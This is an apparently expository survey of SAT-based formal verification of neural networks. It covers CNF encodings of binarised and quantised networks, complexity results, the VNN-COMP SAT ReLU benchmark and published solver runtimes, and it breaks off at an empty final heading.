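# SAT-based verification of AI models at realistic scale

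## What it means to verify a model, and what "scale" measures

Formally verifying an AI model means trying to prove mathematically that a trained model behaves in a specified way on every input in a specified set. The property to be proved consists of the set of allowed inputs and the condition on the outputs. In SAT-based verification, a program translates the model and the property into a formula of Boolean logic, whose variables can only be true or false. A SAT solver then decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Chip designers have long checked circuits this way. The approach is newer for neural networks and other trained models, and the main doubt is whether a solver can finish in reasonable time on models and datasets as large as those in actual use.

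### Testing one input, proving a region

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that running a model on an input and checking the output verifies its behaviour for that input vector only. A handwritten-digit classifier might read greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with 256 brightness levels per pixel. If every pixel of one image can either stay the same or shift by one level, a change no person would notice, then each pixel has at least two possible values. That gives at least 2^784 images, or about 10^236, and a test suite can cover only a negligible fraction of them.

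A proof has to cover them all at once. Write f for the function that the network computes, X for the set of allowed inputs and ψ for the condition on the output. The verification question is whether this statement is true:

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x))

In words, the output meets the condition for every allowed x. Verifiers usually work on the negation instead:

∃x ∈ X: ¬ψ(f(x))

The negation of the property is that some allowed input x breaks the condition. If the solver reports that the negation is unsatisfiable, no such input exists and the property holds. If it reports "satisfiable", the values it found describe a counterexample, an allowed input that breaks the condition.

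The property researchers study most is local robustness. Given an image x₀ that the network correctly classifies as c and a perturbation radius ε, the property holds if the network classifies every image within distance ε of x₀ as c. With the most common choice of distance, each pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others. The network gives every class a score and picks the highest, so the negation is that there is an image x, with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, on which some other class scores at least as high as c. For a network that classifies the ten digits, verification must rule this out for each of the nine other classes.

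This guarantee covers only the surroundings of one image and does not extend to the next image in the dataset. It also assumes that every image within ε should be labelled c, which is a judgement made by whoever chose ε.

### A formula small enough to solve by hand

SAT solvers take their input in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause is an "or" of variables or negated variables. A toy example of verification uses a classifier that reads three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either white (true) or black (false), and outputs "bright" when at least two are white. The property to prove is that the output stays "bright" when at most one pixel of an all-white image is flipped.

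The negation has two parts. At most one pixel is black, so every pair of pixels contains a white one:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

And the answer is not "bright", so at most one pixel is white and every pair contains a black one:

(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

Most modern solvers search such a formula by conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver first guesses a value, say x₁ = true. The fourth and fifth clauses then force x₂ and x₃ to be false, a step called propagation. This violates the third clause, x₂ ∨ x₃. The solver traces the conflict to the guess x₁ = true and adds a new clause, ¬x₁, to rule it out. It then backtracks and propagates again. Now x₁ is false, so x₂ and x₃ must both be true, which violates the sixth clause. Because there is no guess left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The solver has shown this with one guess, without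 checking all eight combinations.

If two flips are allowed, a single weaker clause, x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, replaces the first three, since at least one pixel must stay white. The guess x₁ = true again forces the other two variables to be false, but now no clause fails. The solver reports "satisfiable" and returns the image white, black, black. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the classifier on it.

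Learned clauses accumulate on a large formula. Each one takes memory and slows propagation, so a solver has to keep deleting those that look least useful. In *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the deletion rule in MiniSat, an older and widely used solver, and nearly doubled the number of hard circuit formulas it could finish.

### Sound and complete

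A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. An instance is one verification task, consisting of a model, a property and a time limit. CDCL is sound and complete for Boolean formulas, so a verifier that translates the model exactly and runs CDCL on the result is also sound and complete, at least in theory.

Many faster methods are sound but incomplete. An example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how this incompleteness arises. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it never exceeds 2. A method that tracks only the range of each number computes that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2. It ignores their dependence on the same inputs, so it bounds z only between −4 and 4. If the property is z ≤ 3, this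 method returns "unknown", although the property is true. Running it longer would not change the result. A complete verifier would eventually prove the property, but it may take too long to be practical.

### Why solvers cope with formulas of millions of clauses

SAT is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every formula in time polynomial in its length, and most researchers believe none exists. Verifying networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, x), is also NP-complete. But these results concern the hardest formulas of each size. According to *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026), CDCL solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. *Solving Huge Instances with Intel(R) SAT Solver* (Nadel, 2023) reports the largest industrial figure, solving formulas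 of up to 4.3 billion clauses that encode where to place the cells of a chip.

Clause counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. Nadel also loaded a formula with over 8.5 billion clauses, and it was trivially satisfiable. Multiplier circuits, by contrast, produce small formulas that take very long to solve. With a limit of 10,000 seconds for each of 60 such formulas, MiniSat solved at most 29, even with Cai and colleagues' improved deletion rule, while the stronger solver Kissat solved all 60. Random formulas can be worse. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) describes critically hard ones that are difficult for the best solvers at sizes far below those of routine industrial problems.

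Few people had systematically measured how solving time grows on industrial formulas before Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did so for 766 circuits in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*. For each circuit, they wrote formulas describing its behaviour over increasing numbers of time steps, from 1 up to 100, solved them in order of length, and fitted curves to the solving times. Time grew linearly with formula size for 333 circuits, faster than linearly but still polynomially for 268, and exponentially for 148. The remaining 17 gave too few data points. These labels come from regression, so they describe the range tested and don't prove how solving time grows beyond it. All the formulas came from one benchmark suite and one tool, and the easy families did not look obviously different from the hard ones. An older kind of search without clause learning did much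 worse on the same circuits, with solving time growing linearly for only 169 and exponentially for 236.

Why the easy families are easy remains partly open. Researchers have proposed the ratio of clauses to variables, the width of the graph that connects them and their tendency to form clusters, and Zhang and colleagues found that none of these separates the linear families from the exponential ones. Their preferred explanation, which Singh and colleagues worked out in theory, is that a solver can work through an easy formula piece by piece and carry forward only a short summary of what it has learned so far. For a formula with n variables, cut into k pieces, the theory gives a proof of unsatisfiability of size

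O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c)

where c is the largest number of clauses in any summary, w measures how tangled the worst piece is, and s is the number of clauses from the previous summary that each new clause relies on. Only w and s sit in the exponent. If they grow no faster than the logarithm of n, and k and c no faster than n, the whole expression is polynomial.

The theorem concerns an idealised solver that makes the right guesses. The experiments with real solvers point the same way but are thinner than one would like: with one way of computing the summaries, the solver built them up in order in 102 of the 133 linear families where the check finished, and in 7 of 18 exponential ones. Most of the exponential families ran out of time. A cruder experiment is perhaps more telling. When the team took linear families and shuffled the order of the clauses and of the variables within them, which leaves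 the problem logically the same, solving time rose by 738% on average. (They also swapped true for false in about one variable in a hundred, which does not change the difficulty in principle either.)

All of these formulas describe circuits that engineers designed in regular, repeating parts. A trained network gets its weights from an optimisation procedure, and we have no strong reason to expect its formula to have the same convenient structure. Success on billion-clause chip layouts is therefore weak evidence that solvers can handle networks.

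### Seven things that "scale" can mean

A claim that a verifier "scales" may refer to any of several quantities. The last column of the table below gives their values for a small digit classifier with 784 inputs, one layer of 100 ReLU neurons and ten outputs.

| Quantity | What it counts | In the small digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Learned numbers in the model | 79,510 |
| Neurons | Units that apply an activation function | 100 |
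| Unstable neurons | ReLU neurons that can be active or inactive within the allowed inputs | 0 to 100, depending on the image and ε |
| Varying input dimensions | Inputs that the property allows to change | 784, or 9 if only a 3-by-3 patch may change |
| Perturbation radius (ε) | How far each of those inputs may move | One brightness level, for example |
| Variables and clauses | Size of the formula after translation | Depends on the translation |
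| Instances | Number of separate verification tasks | 10,000 for a test set of 10,000 images at one radius |

The number of unstable neurons deserves the most attention, but headlines rarely mention it. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If its incoming value stays between 0.5 and 2 for every allowed input, the neuron always passes the value on. If the incoming value can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, the neuron is unstable, and the search may have to consider the positive and negative cases separately. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k combinations of cases, which is about a million for k = 20 and about 10^15 for k = 50. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but these combinations are the source of the exponential running time.

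The number of unstable neurons depends largely on the radius ε. At ε = 0 there are none, and verification only requires running the network once. As ε grows, more neurons can switch between cases. A large network at a tiny radius can therefore be easier to verify than a small network at a large radius. If a paper reports the size of its network without the radius, readers can't tell how hard the verification problem was.

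The number of inputs also matters, because some verifiers split the input region into smaller boxes. Halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for a controller that reads five physical quantities, but 2^784 for the 784-pixel digit image. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore describe input splitting as suited to control tasks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

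The same paper shows how much the measures can differ. One of its test networks has 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which makes about 1.07 billion weights. That parameter count is in the range of a small language model, but the network has only one hidden layer and the radius was 0.01. The experiment measured the memory needed to calculate bounds, which was 26.8 gigabytes on one graphics processor or about half that on each of two. It did not prove any property of the network. The result is useful engineering, but calling it "verification of billion-parameter models" would be badly misleading.

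### Running time and timeouts

Worst-case theory establishes little about particular formulas, so it is more useful to measure how many instances a verifier settles, and how long each takes, for given models, properties and hardware. The results depend on the timeout, the time limit after which a run stops without a verdict. A timeout is not evidence that the property is false, and it does not show that a slightly longer run would have failed.

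The yearly SAT Competition gives a sense of the usual limits for SAT solvers. Its *Competition Tracks* page for 2026 allows ordinary, sequential solvers 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per formula. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best sequential solver that year solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds. A verdict of "unsatisfiable" counted only if a separate checker could confirm the solver's proof within a further 45,000 seconds. Memory was also a limit, and some runs crashed while reading very large formulas or checking very long proofs.

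Hardware also changes these counts, so a count of solved instances means little without the machine and the time limit. In *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the research group SAtRes reports that its parallel solver Mallob solved 300 formulas on 32 processor cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 on 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds.

Average runtimes can also be misleading when they leave out unsolved instances. Suppose a verifier solves 90 of 100 instances in 10 seconds each and times out at 5,000 seconds on the other ten. Its average over the solved instances is 10 seconds. Under the SAT Competition's scoring rule, which counts each unsolved instance as twice the time limit, its average is 1,009 seconds.

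When running time grows exponentially, a longer time limit helps little. If each additional unstable neuron doubles the running time, raising the limit from one hour to a thousand hours allows about ten more neurons. An increase in the number of instances is easier to handle because they can run on separate machines, but the total computation can still be large. Verifying 10,000 images at up to 5,000 seconds each could occupy one machine for 579 days.

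## Translating between networks and Boolean formulas: instance size and worst-case difficulty

Before a SAT solver can check a network, a program must encode the network's arithmetic as clauses. This step can turn a few hundred neurons into hundreds of millions of clauses, so verification may fail before the search begins. Binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, are the easiest to translate because one Boolean variable can represent each value.

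### A binarised neuron counts its inputs

A binarised neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum reaches a threshold t and −1 if it does not. A product is +1 when the input and its weight have the same sign, and −1 otherwise. If m of the n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when

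m ≥ (n + t) / 2

Logicians call a condition of the form "at least k of these n literals are true" a cardinality constraint, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Here k is (n + t)/2 rounded up, and an input with weight −1 appears negated.

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, work through a neuron with three inputs and the weights +1, −1 and +1. Their networks apply batch normalisation between the sum and the sign, a step that shifts and rescales the sum by learned amounts. In the example, the neuron outputs +1 when

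0.1 · (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) + 0.1 ≥ 0

This simplifies to x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0, so t is 0 and k is 3/2 rounded up, or 2. If "true" stands for +1, the output is true exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. The learned decimals only move the threshold, and the translation stays exact. A negative scaling factor would change "at least" to "at most". Another neuron in the same example has a threshold of −3, which gives k = 0. It outputs +1 for every input, so a program can replace it with a constant.

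The output layer requires comparing class scores. Subtracting one score from another cancels every input that has the same weight in both, so the comparison is again a cardinality constraint on the remaining inputs.

### Writing a count as clauses

Without extra variables, "at least k of n" requires one clause for every group of n − k + 1 literals, because each such group must contain a true literal. "At least two of three", as in the toy classifier with three pixels, requires three clauses, while "at least 50 of 100" requires about 10^29.

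Encoders avoid this explosion by adding variables that keep a running total. The best-known method is the sequential counter from Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*. It encodes "at most k of n", which is enough here, because "at least 50 of 100 inputs agree" means the same as "at most 50 disagree". Call the literals x₁ to xₙ, and let the new variable s(i, j) stand for "at least j of the first i literals are true". For each i, the clauses enforce four rules:

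xᵢ → s(i, 1)

s(i−1, j) → s(i, j)

xᵢ ∧ s(i−1, j−1) → s(i, j)

¬(xᵢ ∧ s(i−1, k))

The first rule starts the count, and the next two carry the total forward and raise it by one. The last forbids another true literal once the total has reached k. Each implication is a single clause, so every literal between the first and the last costs 2k + 1 clauses. The first literal costs k and the last costs 1. The constraint therefore needs (n − 1)k extra variables and

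(n − 2)(2k + 1) + k + 1 = 2nk + n − 3k − 1

clauses. With n = 100 and k = 50 that comes to 4,950 variables and 9,949 clauses. A layer of 100 such neurons takes 994,900 clauses, although the layer itself has only 10,000 weights of one bit each.

Even this is an underestimate for a neuron, because the clauses above only forbid too many true literals, whereas the next layer needs a variable that is true when the count reaches k and false when it does not. Narodytska and colleagues therefore use a counter whose rules hold in both directions. Each neuron then takes (n − 1)(4k − 1) + k + 1 = 19,752 clauses, and the layer nearly two million. A careful program can drop almost half of the counter variables, since some of them, such as "at least 40 of the first 10", are false from the start. But when k is about half of n, the number of clauses still grows with the square of the number of inputs. A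 neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a digit image needs about 1.2 million clauses, and a first layer of 500 such neurons about 614 million.

Sinz also gives a much smaller encoding, which adds the literals up as binary numbers and needs 7n clauses and 2n variables, or 700 clauses for 100 inputs. But with the sequential counter, the solver detects a conflict by propagation, without further guessing, as soon as too many literals are true. The compact encoding does not guarantee this. The experimental evidence on which encoding runs fastest is mixed. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, notes that earlier studies had contradicted one another, and found the sequential counter the fastest of three encodings on a family of combinatorial problems. The comparison did not include Sinz's compact encoding, and the test cases were not networks.

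The form of the constraints adds to the difficulty caused by the formula's size. Suppose a neuron's output is true exactly when at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true, and the solver has set x₁ to true. If the output were already set to true, the solver could infer that x₂ is false and x₃ is true. Inside a network, the output usually has no value yet, so the solver can infer nothing and has to guess another variable's value. Narodytska and colleagues point out that nearly all the constraints in such a formula are equivalences like this one, so the solver can go deep into the search before it reaches a conflict.

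### Shrinking the formula

The property being verified can make the formula much smaller. In the networks of Narodytska and colleagues, the first step compares each greyscale pixel with a learned threshold and outputs +1 or −1. When the property is local robustness, only pixels within ε of their threshold can change sign, so the rest enter the formula as constants.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 inputs to the earlier neuron, which needs 50 agreements, are constant and that 45 of those agree. The neuron then needs five agreements among the other ten inputs, which the one-way counter encodes in 94 clauses instead of 9,949. If at least 50 or fewer than 40 of the constant inputs agree, the output is constant too and the neuron needs no counter. Constant outputs then simplify the next layer. A program can find them by computing lower and upper limits for every sum, layer by layer, before it writes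 any clauses.

The saving shrinks as ε grows and in deeper layers, where fewer values stay constant. Narodytska and colleagues therefore also changed the training. They rounded small weights to zero, which removes those inputs from the count, and in some networks they added a term to the training objective that rewards neurons whose sign cannot change. Some versions also had an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. Every network had four hidden layers, with 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. The table gives the average formula size for handwritten digits at ε = 5.

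| Training | Non-zero parameters | Test accuracy | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binarised | 623,000 | 96.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sparse | 32,000 | 96.4% | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Sparse, stable signs | 32,000 | 95.9% | 42,000 | 146,000 |
| Sparse, L1 | 20,000 | 96.0% | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Sparse, L1, stable signs | 20,000 | 95.2% | 11,000 | 33,000 |

For the ordinary network, most attempts ran out of memory and the rest timed out. An earlier encoding from 2018 needed millions of variables and clauses for a much smaller network at the same ε.

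This is a large gain for less than two points of accuracy, but it requires control over the training. Someone who receives a finished network gets only the savings from constant inputs and neurons. Training for stable signs makes the network easier to analyse, but it can also make it easier to fool. Among 100 test images at ε = 5, the solver found a successful attack on 13 for the sparse network with the L1 penalty, and on 43 after the team had also trained it for stable signs.

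### Eight bits instead of one

Few deployed networks are binarised. Networks quantised to 8-bit integers are far more common, and *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) cites Tesla's Autopilot hardware as one system built mainly to run them. A neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum, drops the lowest bits of the result and clamps it to a fixed range.

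A proof about a real-valued network, which ignores rounding, does not carry over to the quantised one. Earlier work that Henzinger and colleagues cite found properties that held at one precision and failed at another. Rounding also turns the activation function into a step function with one step per representable value, which makes the linear-programming methods that suit ReLU networks extremely inefficient. The established exact method is to encode the arithmetic bit by bit.

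The cost of one multiplication follows from a textbook circuit. To multiply two 8-bit numbers, it uses 64 AND gates for the products of single bits, then 48 full adders and 8 half adders to sum them. An AND gate takes 3 clauses. A full adder, which adds three bits and returns a sum bit and a carry bit, takes 14, and a half adder, which adds two, takes 7. Altogether that is

64 · 3 + 48 · 14 + 8 · 7 = 920

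clauses and 176 extra variables.

A trained network is a little easier to encode because its weights are constants. Multiplying by a constant only requires adding shifted copies of the input, one for each 1 in the weight's binary form. A weight with four 1s takes three additions, or roughly 340 clauses. For a neuron with 100 such inputs, summing the products takes about 1,700 more full adders. The total is around 57,000 clauses, about three times as many as the two-way counter uses for a binarised neuron with the same number of inputs.

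The factor of three is a smaller problem than the full adder's sum bit, which is true when an odd number of the adder's three inputs are true. Knowing two inputs therefore reveals nothing about the sum bit, and propagation stalls until almost every bit has a value. Multiplier circuits are built from the same parts, and SAT solvers struggle with them even though their formulas are small. Constant inputs also help less than in a binarised network, where a pixel leaves at most one bit open. Here, a change of one brightness level can leave all eight bits open, because 127 is 01111111 in binary and 128 is 10000000.

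Henzinger and colleagues shrink the formula much as one would for binarised networks. They compute in advance which values cannot vary, give each number only as many bits as it needs, and remove repeated bit-level computations.

### Every formula is also a network

Encoding a neuron with 100 inputs as a Boolean formula takes thousands of clauses, but a network can represent a clause with a single neuron. The proof that verification is hard relies mainly on this second translation, from formulas to networks.

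Start from a 3-SAT formula, a CNF formula with three literals in every clause, and call its number of variables v and its number of clauses c. The network gets one input per variable, and each input can be any number from 0 to 1. A plain literal has the value x, and a negated one the value 1 − x. For each clause, add a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, 1 − the sum of the three literal values). The clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, for instance, becomes

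ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

When every input is exactly 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is y₁ = 1 − (the sum of all clause neurons' outputs), so y₁ equals 1 only when every clause is true.

Inputs between 0 and 1 spoil this. If every input is 1/2, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, every clause neuron outputs 0, and even a contradictory formula looks satisfiable. To rule out such inputs, add two neurons per variable and compute

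ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This term rises from 0 to 1/2 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Let the second output, y₂, be the sum of these terms over all variables, so y₂ is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The formula is satisfiable if and only if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The network has just one hidden layer, with c + 2v neurons. A verifier that can answer this question for every network can therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula.

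Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, used a reduction from 3-SAT in 2017 to show that ReLU verification is NP-complete. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in that proof and extended the result to networks with a single hidden layer. NP-completeness means that the problem is at least as hard as SAT and also no harder. It is no harder because, if someone guesses correctly which ReLU neurons are active on a counterexample, only linear inequalities remain, and these take polynomial time to solve.

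The NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample, which is a single input. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and no known proof method always gives short proofs. A proof of robustness may have to cover exponentially many cases.

### A harder class for quantised networks, with a catch

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A typical example is deciding whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true, such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that exactly one of the two is true".

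The proof encodes a truth table as a single number. In this example x₁ can be false or true, so the network represents it by the constant two-bit word 01, with one bit per case. For x₂ the network accepts any two-bit word as input. The property to check applies the formula to the two words bit by bit. With x₂ = 10, exactly one of the two bits in each position is 1, so the result is 11 and the quantified formula is true. With k variables under "for every", each word needs 2^k bits.

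The theorem assumes that word widths are written in binary, so a word of 2^k bits adds only about k digits to the size of the problem. Actual networks use 8-bit words, and perhaps 32-bit words for intermediate sums. At a fixed width, the bit-by-bit translation gives a CNF formula of polynomial size, so the problem is in NP. Henzinger and colleagues use their theorem to explain why verifiers can handle larger real-valued networks than quantised ones. It does not explain the gap for 8-bit networks, where poor propagation through adders seems a likelier cause.

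### Whether few inputs make verification easy

The reduction from 3-SAT needs one network input per variable, so it does not establish that verification is hard for networks with few inputs, such as a controller with five. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that having few inputs mostly does not remove the difficulty.

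A ReLU network cuts its input space into regions and computes a plain linear function within each. With d inputs, ℓ layers (of which ℓ − 1 are hidden) and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions is at most of the order of

n^((ℓ−1)·d)

A verifier could check the regions one by one. If d and ℓ are both fixed, the running time is polynomial in n, so the problem is formally easy, but the exponent limits how useful this is in practice. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the expression is 10^4 with two inputs and 10^10 with five.

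Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n, for example by running in 2^d · n² steps. This holds even for one hidden layer and the simple question of whether the output is ever positive. They also show that the exponent must grow in proportion to d if the exponential time hypothesis holds, meaning that 3-SAT has no algorithm with less than exponential running time. Going through all the regions is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. If the number of layers may grow, the question is NP-hard even with a single input. Approximating the network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

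These results again describe the worst networks of each size. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so the bound on their number of regions is about 50^30, or 10^51. Several current verifiers nevertheless settle all 186 standard ACAS Xu instances within two minutes each.

### Random formulas as a test for verifiers

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed as a check for bugs and which uses the reduction. Most verification benchmarks have no known correct verdicts, but Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas and turned them into networks, so the right verdict for each network was known in advance. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and between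 one and five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, at most 700, and two outputs that work like y₁ and y₂ above.

| Tool | Unsatisfiable formulas proven (of 50) | Satisfiable formulas solved (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 44 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 | 18 |
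| SobolBox | 0 | 10 | 10 |

SobolBox also received penalties for 33 incorrect answers. It searches for violations by sampling, and when it finds none, it may report that the property holds without having proved it.

The competition caps the total time limits for each benchmark at six hours, so tools had an average of at most 216 seconds per formula. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, which is within the benchmark's range, but at 100 variables a modern SAT solver settles even those in well under a second. By contrast, PyRAT, which came third in the competition overall, left 41 of the benchmark's 50 unsatisfiable formulas unproven.

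So the verifiers fail because the translation hides the formulas' Boolean structure, not because the formulas are hard. A SAT solver works with clauses over true and false, and one guess often forces many other values. A network verifier works with continuous inputs, so it also has to rule out all the fractional ones. In the construction above, every clause neuron and one of the two extra neurons per variable are unstable at the start, meaning they can be either active or inactive. With 100 variables and 500 clauses, 600 of the network's 700 neurons are unstable.

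PyRAT found a satisfying assignment for all 50 satisfiable formulas and had trouble only with proving formulas unsatisfiable, which fits the pattern that counterexamples are easier to find than proofs. The three tools with perfect scores search in very different ways. NeuralSAT uses clause learning like a SAT solver, α,β-CROWN computes bounds and splits cases on a graphics processor, and CORA encloses the possible outputs in geometric shapes. Clause learning is evidently not essential for formulas this small. Larger formulas might reveal differences in the tools' performance, but the benchmark stops at 100 variables.

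### What this means for trained networks

Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on all of them unless P = NP. Even with improvements, any complete tool will be too slow on some networks, so users will need time limits. A vendor who guarantees fast verification of arbitrary networks is either wrong or has given up completeness.

The networks people train may not be among the hard ones. The reduction uses hand-picked, exact weights such as 1 and 2, a pattern that training is unlikely to produce. The hardness may depend on these exact values, in which case a little random noise in the weights would make the networks easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on contrived problems but fast on slightly perturbed versions of them.

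Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that the guess fails for ReLU networks. The proof uses a different reduction, with four neurons per clause, in which fractional inputs never beat exact ones. Each true clause adds 1/3 to the output and each false clause adds nothing, so for m clauses the maximum output is

(m − u) / 3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian then uses formulas that are either satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling the two kinds apart is still NP-hard, and the network's maximum output now lies at least m/60 above or below the threshold in the property. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight and bias also shifts the output in proportion to m, but by less. The probability that the noise changes the correct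 verdict is at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.03% for 64 clauses and shrinks quickly from there. A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for SAT.

The wide gap matters for the argument. In a numerical comparison, Soltanalian used networks whose formulas contain only one unavoidable false clause, regardless of size. As these networks grew from 32 to 4,096 neurons, the noise that the proof could tolerate fell from about 0.001 to less than 0.00001. The theorem is recent and comes from a technical report with a single author, who made substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. It deserves an independent check before anyone relies on it.

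Even if it holds, it concerns the worst starting network plus noise, and trained networks aren't produced that way. Soltanalian lists conditions under which fast algorithms remain possible: few inputs, few unstable neurons, outputs that only rise as the inputs rise, special architectures, and wide margins that result from training. Whoever designs and trains the network controls several of these. Training made a large difference for the sparse binarised networks. With the same layers, ordinary training gave formulas that mostly exhausted the memory, while training with verification in mind gave formulas of 20,000 clauses.

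## Running times of SAT solvers on binarised networks, quantised networks and tree ensembles

Most published running times for plain SAT solving of neural networks are for binarised networks. The mean solving time fell from over a minute per image in 2017 to a few milliseconds in 2020. Solvers improved over those years, but the networks changed more, and some lost much of their accuracy in the process.

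### The first measurements

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues published the first exact SAT encoding of a binarised network in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017), at about the same time as a separate group around Chih-Hong Cheng. Their network had a hidden layer of 200 neurons followed by three of 100, with about 198,000 one-bit weights in total. Trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it was 95.7% accurate. Trained on two harder variants, it was 71% accurate on rotated digits and 70% accurate on digits with a patch of a black-and-white picture behind them.

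The team took 200 correctly classified test images from each dataset and gave the solver Glucose 300 seconds per image to find a counterexample or prove that none exists. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses. The table shows how many of the 200 images Glucose settled, with the mean time for those images in brackets. The radius ε is in brightness levels out of 256.

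| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 180 (77 s) | 187 (78 s) | 191 (80 s) |
| Rotated digits | 179 (57 s) | 193 (62 s) | 196 (63 s) |
| Digits on pictures | 191 (18 s) | 107 (44 s) | 104 (49 s) |

The results in the first two rows improve as ε grows, even though a larger region should be harder to search. The third dataset, the only one for which the team separated proofs from counterexamples, suggests an explanation. Glucose proved 138 images robust at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3 and only three at ε = 5. At ε = 5 it also found counterexamples for 101 images and ran out of time on 96. A high count of settled images at a large radius may therefore mean mostly that the network is easy to fool.

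The team also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. One half generates a possible output of that layer, and the other checks whether the rest of the network would misclassify it. If not, the solver identifies which of the layer's values were responsible and rules out every output that shares them. For ε = 1, this cut the mean time from 77 to 34 seconds on plain digits and from 57 to 14 seconds on rotated ones, but it settled fewer plain digits (171 against 180). Integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, did worse than both SAT methods on every dataset and settled only 130 plain digits at ε = 1.

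### Networks trained for the solver

Three years later, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) cut the time limit to 100 seconds for their larger network, which has about three times as many weights as the first. Most runs on the dense version ran out of memory. With sparse weights, Glucose reached an answer for at least 95 of 100 images in all but one combination of dataset, radius and training method. They tested radii up to 20 brightness levels, four times the earlier maximum.

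Most of the speedup came from sparsity. Rewarding neurons whose sign cannot change made the solver a further three to six times faster. The L1 penalty helped a lot on plain digits but only slightly on digits placed on pictures and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

The sparse networks were slightly less accurate than the dense one on plain digits but more accurate on the other two datasets. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to between 82.9% and 84.1% on clothing, and from 74.3% to between 78.2% and 80.0% on digits with pictures. The most likely reason is that the dense network overfitted, although the experiment did not test this.

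The team reports an overall gain of 10 to 20 times over earlier work, but the comparison uses different networks and time limits, so the figure is only a rough guide. The same training also helped CPLEX, a commercial integer programming solver that, like the SAT solvers, could solve few instances on the dense networks. Sparse networks therefore seem easier to verify in general, not just with SAT.

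### A solver that counts

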